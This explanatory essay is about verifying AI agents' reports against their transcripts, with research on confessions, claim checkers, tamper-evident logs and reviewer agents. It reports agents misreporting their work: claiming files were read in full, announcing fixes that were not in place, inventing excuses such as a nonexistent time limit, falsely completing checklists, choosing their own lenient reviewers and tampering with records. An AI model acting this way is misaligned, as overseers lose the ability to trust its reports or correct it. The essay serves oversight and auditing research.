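NASA's system depends on pilots trusting that their reports won't lead to punishment. A model may not need that trust, but developers must still keep the reward for its confession separate from the score for its original answer. If many confessions mention the same trick, a developer can fix the grader that the trick exploits, much as the FAA might rewrite a confusing instruction after several pilots misread it. If the developer instead lowers the score of each answer that a model confesses to faking, confessing once again reduces the model's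 reward, and training may teach it not to confess.

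## Checking reports against the record of the work

A confession is still the agent's own account of what it did. Anyone with the transcript can compare the agent's report with its actions, and this check works even if the agent is dishonest.

### One claim at a time

Most false reports are partly accurate, so a verdict on the whole report isn't much use. A checker, which may be a person, a program or another model, can work through it in three steps:

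1. Split the report into claims that a record could confirm or refute.
2. For each claim, find the action or result in the transcript that bears on it.
3. Label the claim as supported, contradicted or beyond the evidence.

Suppose the agent that opened 25 of the 40 payments files makes three claims in its report.

| Claim | What the transcript contains | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "The login page accepts an empty password" | A test in which an empty password worked | Supported |
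| "I read all 40 files in full" | Text from 25 files | Contradicted |
| "The program never logs card numbers" | No such logging in the 25 files | Beyond the evidence |

The last claim may well be true, and the user could find out by having someone open the other 15 files.

The record has to concern the same thing as the claim. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that uploaded a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The service had passed a health check but was still running the old version. A checker that looked only for a successful health check would have marked the claim as supported.

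The wording of a claim also determines how much evidence it needs. Smyth and colleagues counted a file as opened on the evidence of one distinctive line, and 17.8% of the runs that opened every file by this rule had covered less than half of the lines. If an agent claims to have read the files "in full", the checker has to count the lines it covered.

Checking each claim in a report against the record can miss omissions. "I reviewed the payments program and found two faults" contains no false claim, even if the agent never opened some of the program's files. To catch the omission, the checker also has to start from the request, list the files that the agent didn't open, and see whether the report mentions them.

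### How well a model can check claims

Yang and colleagues built a checker called FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It receives a report and the session up to that point, but none of the user's later complaints. It picks out the checkable claims and labels each one faithful or unfaithful, citing its evidence. Its instructions on what to look for are based on the researchers' categories of error. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same material and simply asked, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?"

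They ran both on 419 reports and scored them on the 2,356 claims that human annotators had been able to settle. The published percentages imply these counts:

| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught, out of 484 | 421 | 289 |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 63 | 195 |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged, out of 1,872 | 42 | 78 |

The researchers summarize these results with a score called macro-F1. Precision is the share of flagged claims that really are unfaithful, and recall is the share of unfaithful claims that the checker flags. For FaithDetector, precision is 421 out of 463, or 90.9%, and recall is 421 out of 484, or 87.0%. F1 combines the two:

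F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This gives 88.9% for unfaithful claims. The same calculation gives 97.2% for faithful claims, and macro-F1 is the average of the two, 93.06%, about 13 points above the baseline's 80.42%. Accuracy would be misleading here because most claims are faithful. A checker that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of about 79% but a macro-F1 of only 44%.

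One agent reported that a list had "infinite scroll", but its code loaded more items only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector caught this and the baseline didn't. FaithDetector also flagged some claims unreasonably. For example, an agent reported that an installation command had created a certain file, as that command normally does. The installation had succeeded, but FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards.

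It wrongly flagged 2.2% of faithful claims. If the errors are independent, an entirely accurate report with six claims, about the average number, has about a 13% chance of at least one false alarm.

The comparison doesn't show that the error categories caused the improvement, because the baseline also lacked the instruction to judge every claim. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their annotations may share errors with the detector, which would make the scores too high.

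### Ten claims that a fix was in place

*PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* reports a much smaller audit of a live system with many agents. One agent coordinated the others and announced fixes to the platform's code, often marking them "PASS". In October 2026, researchers checked the ten announced fixes that named a specific code change, using fixed rules to look for each one in the file the agent had named. Four of the ten fixes failed this check.

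Ten claims are far too few to estimate a general failure rate, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 12% to 74%. The researchers also operated the agent whose claims they checked, and they did not test whether any of the fixes worked.

The audit doesn't clearly establish that any of the four fixes was missing. In two cases, the code was in a different file. In the third, it was in a file with the right name but in a folder that wasn't searched. In the fourth, the code was in the area searched, and the researchers call their own verdict "not reproducible". The 40% figure is therefore better evidence of inaccurate locations and an unreliable check than of invented fixes.

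The researchers also tested whether each file had changed at or after the time of the announcement, and three had not. A mechanical check applies this rule consistently, but the rule is strange, because an honest agent would normally change the file before announcing the fix.

### Organizing and protecting the record

In a long session, a reviewer may struggle to find the few entries that bear on a claim. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool that turns the transcript into a graph linking claims to evidence. The tool runs alongside the agent and copies the agent's messages, tool calls and results unchanged. A model then groups these into pieces of work and adds links between them, for example from a command to the file it produced, from a test to the change it checked, or from a result to the claim it supports. The reviewer starts from a claim and follows the links back to the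 original records.

In one of their examples, an agent added a function to a software library, and the first version passed its tests. The agent then noticed a case that the function didn't handle, corrected it and ran a second set of tests. The agent's final message mentioned one passing run, but the graph showed which tests covered which behaviour.

Kim and colleagues present two such sessions but do not measure whether reviewers catch more false claims with the graph. A model adds the links, so some may be missing or wrong, and the researchers call the graph an aid to auditing, not a source of truth. In the 40-file review, the copied tool calls would show which 25 files the agent had opened even if the model's links were missing or wrong.

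The record should come from the software that runs the agent, not from the agent. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) studied a model that filled in a structured record while writing its answer. In the one scenario tested, the record mirrored the answer, so it was not an independent check.

Agents may also tamper with records, as some did in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. *Soei* (2026) describes a prototype log in which each entry includes a code computed from its own contents and the previous entry's code. Changing an old entry breaks the codes after it, which reveals the tampering, but the log can't show that an entry was true to begin with. For example, if an agent runs a script that only prints "40 files read", the log will preserve that output.

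### Reviewers who believe the worker

Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, often used a second agent to review the first agent's work. On fairly simple tasks, this gave him a reasonable picture of the work if he told the reviewer not to trust existing descriptions. On harder tasks, the first agent's write-up sometimes persuaded the reviewer that the agent had achieved something it hadn't. This occasionally happened even when he had told the reviewer to look for the exact kind of cheating the first agent had used. Runs in which the agent cheated could therefore accomplish less but get better reviews.

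Some reviews were more lenient because the worker had launched the reviewer and written its instructions. When a reviewer found unfinished work, the worker often made up an excuse, such as a time limit that didn't exist, or listed the work as future work. Reviewers often accepted these excuses.

Greenblatt also gave agents a checklist to complete before they stopped. The agents would fix some of the problems it revealed and then skip through the remaining steps, so he made them go back to the start each time. The checklist was still a report by the agents on their own work, and they sometimes falsely wrote the confirmation that he required before they could stop.

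*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) found no such persuasion on average in a randomized test. Language models judged code changes that 21 agent configurations made for 100 software issues. The judges saw either the agent's final message about that change or its message about a different issue. Seeing the matching message changed how often they wrongly accepted the code by between −1.2 and +0.7 percentage points, depending on the judge, and no difference was statistically significant.

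Both results can be right. A judge deciding whether a code change resolves a specific issue can read the code, while Greenblatt's tasks were often open-ended, which gave the reviewer more reason to rely on the write-up. A few agents' messages could also mislead judges without much effect on the average.

Greenblatt had the most success with reviewers told to distrust the write-up and look for particular kinds of cheating. A separate planning agent also helped by dividing the task, comparing the finished work with the instructions, and giving anything missing to a new worker. He estimates that measures tailored to his tasks resolved about 80% of one problem and 50% of a related one. These are only his impressions, but they are consistent with research on human auditors about who should choose the reviewer.

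### Audits of human projects

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement in a randomly chosen group of factories. Auditors for this group were assigned at random, were paid from a central fund, and knew that someone might recheck their readings. They were 80% less likely than other auditors to falsely report that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories in this group polluted less.

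The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the choice of auditor alone. But an agent that launches its own reviewer is in much the same position as a factory that hires its own auditor. The user's software should choose the reviewer and write its instructions.

Benjamin Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia, where the government normally audited about 4% of such projects. He told randomly selected villages in advance that they would be audited. Engineers then dug samples from the finished roads to estimate what each had really cost. The gap between the official cost and the engineers' estimate was about 28% in villages without the warning and 19% in villages with it.

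The audits seem to have made the accounts more accurate mainly by changing what officials did with the money. An agent that learns in training that someone will check could likewise change how it works, by opening more files. Olken also found that in the villages that expected an audit, relatives of local officials got more of the jobs on the project. People who expect a check may move their misconduct to where it is less likely to count against them.

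Software projects are hard to audit because so much of the evidence comes from the staff. Keil, Smith and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* that even an aggressive audit team can't make up for staff who misreport and withhold information. Someone auditing an AI agent has a considerable advantage, since the transcript records each tool call whether or not the agent mentions it in its report.

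### What checking costs

Failing to check also takes time. Yang and colleagues found that when users disputed a false claim, resolving the dispute took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent and tool time. The median was 5.6 minutes, so a few disputes took much longer than the rest. These times exclude users' reading and thinking.

Heavy checking can do more harm than good. Greenblatt's final arrangement mostly prevented agents from stopping early, but it slowed the work and produced a lot of bloat. He found that a very thorough checklist was counterproductive with Claude Opus 4.6 because the agent spent too long on unproductive steps.

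Running a quick screen on every report and checking only the suspicious ones can save money. Advani's word-based program takes about a millisecond per run, while a language model takes about four seconds. When the program flagged 10% of the customer-service runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, while the best language-model judge caught 13%. Half of the program's flags were false alarms, which is acceptable if a person or a better checker reviews each one. The program is also easy to fool, since rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style changed its verdict in roughly 20–25% of cases.

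Developers can also check a random sample of reports during training. With the invented scores used earlier, honest reports scored higher on average than false ones if the grader caught at least 53% of false claims. A checker that catches 87% of the false claims it examines would have to examine about 61% of reports to reach that rate. If a detected false claim scored −3 instead of −0.5, checking about 23% of reports would be enough. Checking fewer reports therefore requires harsher penalties, which also fall on accurate reports that the checker wrongly flags.

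Even this is optimistic, because the agents in Yang and colleagues' study had not trained against FaithDetector. The researchers warn that training against an imperfect detector may teach agents to evade it.

They also recommend scoring the report separately from the work. *Self-Reports Are Not Verification* (2026) supports this, because selecting for better results in a search task improved the search but didn't select for more accurate reports. Yang and colleagues suggest testing any scoring method on overstated, accurate and too-cautious reports of the same work, since a method that penalizes only false claims would reward agents for saying as little as possible.

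### Work that no record settles

An accurate record of each step may not show whether the whole task succeeded. *RUIBench* added automatic checks of whether a robot had grasped or placed an object, and these agreed with human labels 88.6% of the time. But agents that were told about failed actions still claimed completion at the end of 81.2% of failed attempts, down from 87.5% without that information.

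Some records don't contain the information needed to check a claim. Yang and colleagues could not resolve 56 of 395 disputed claims because the records lacked the relevant facts. The audit of "PASS" claims excluded eight of the 18 announced items because they concerned the system's behaviour, which couldn't be determined from its source code.

Sometimes a developer can supply the missing evidence, such as the result of running a program as a user would. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), a judge accepted 40% of the changes that made the work worse in a task where the transcript didn't show whether the work had succeeded. The same judge correctly rejected pointless edits in another task, where it could see from the work itself whether it met five requirements, such as having a form and an email field.

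No such evidence exists for a research plan whose value experts dispute. Greenblatt expects misleading reports to persist longest in this kind of work. A checker can still confirm that the agent read the sources it cites and ran the analyses it describes, but not that the plan is good. Checking the transcript can be insufficient even for mathematical proofs, which do have right answers. The transcript can show whether the agent saw every line of all 240 proofs, but someone has to check the mathematics to find out whether the proofs are valid.
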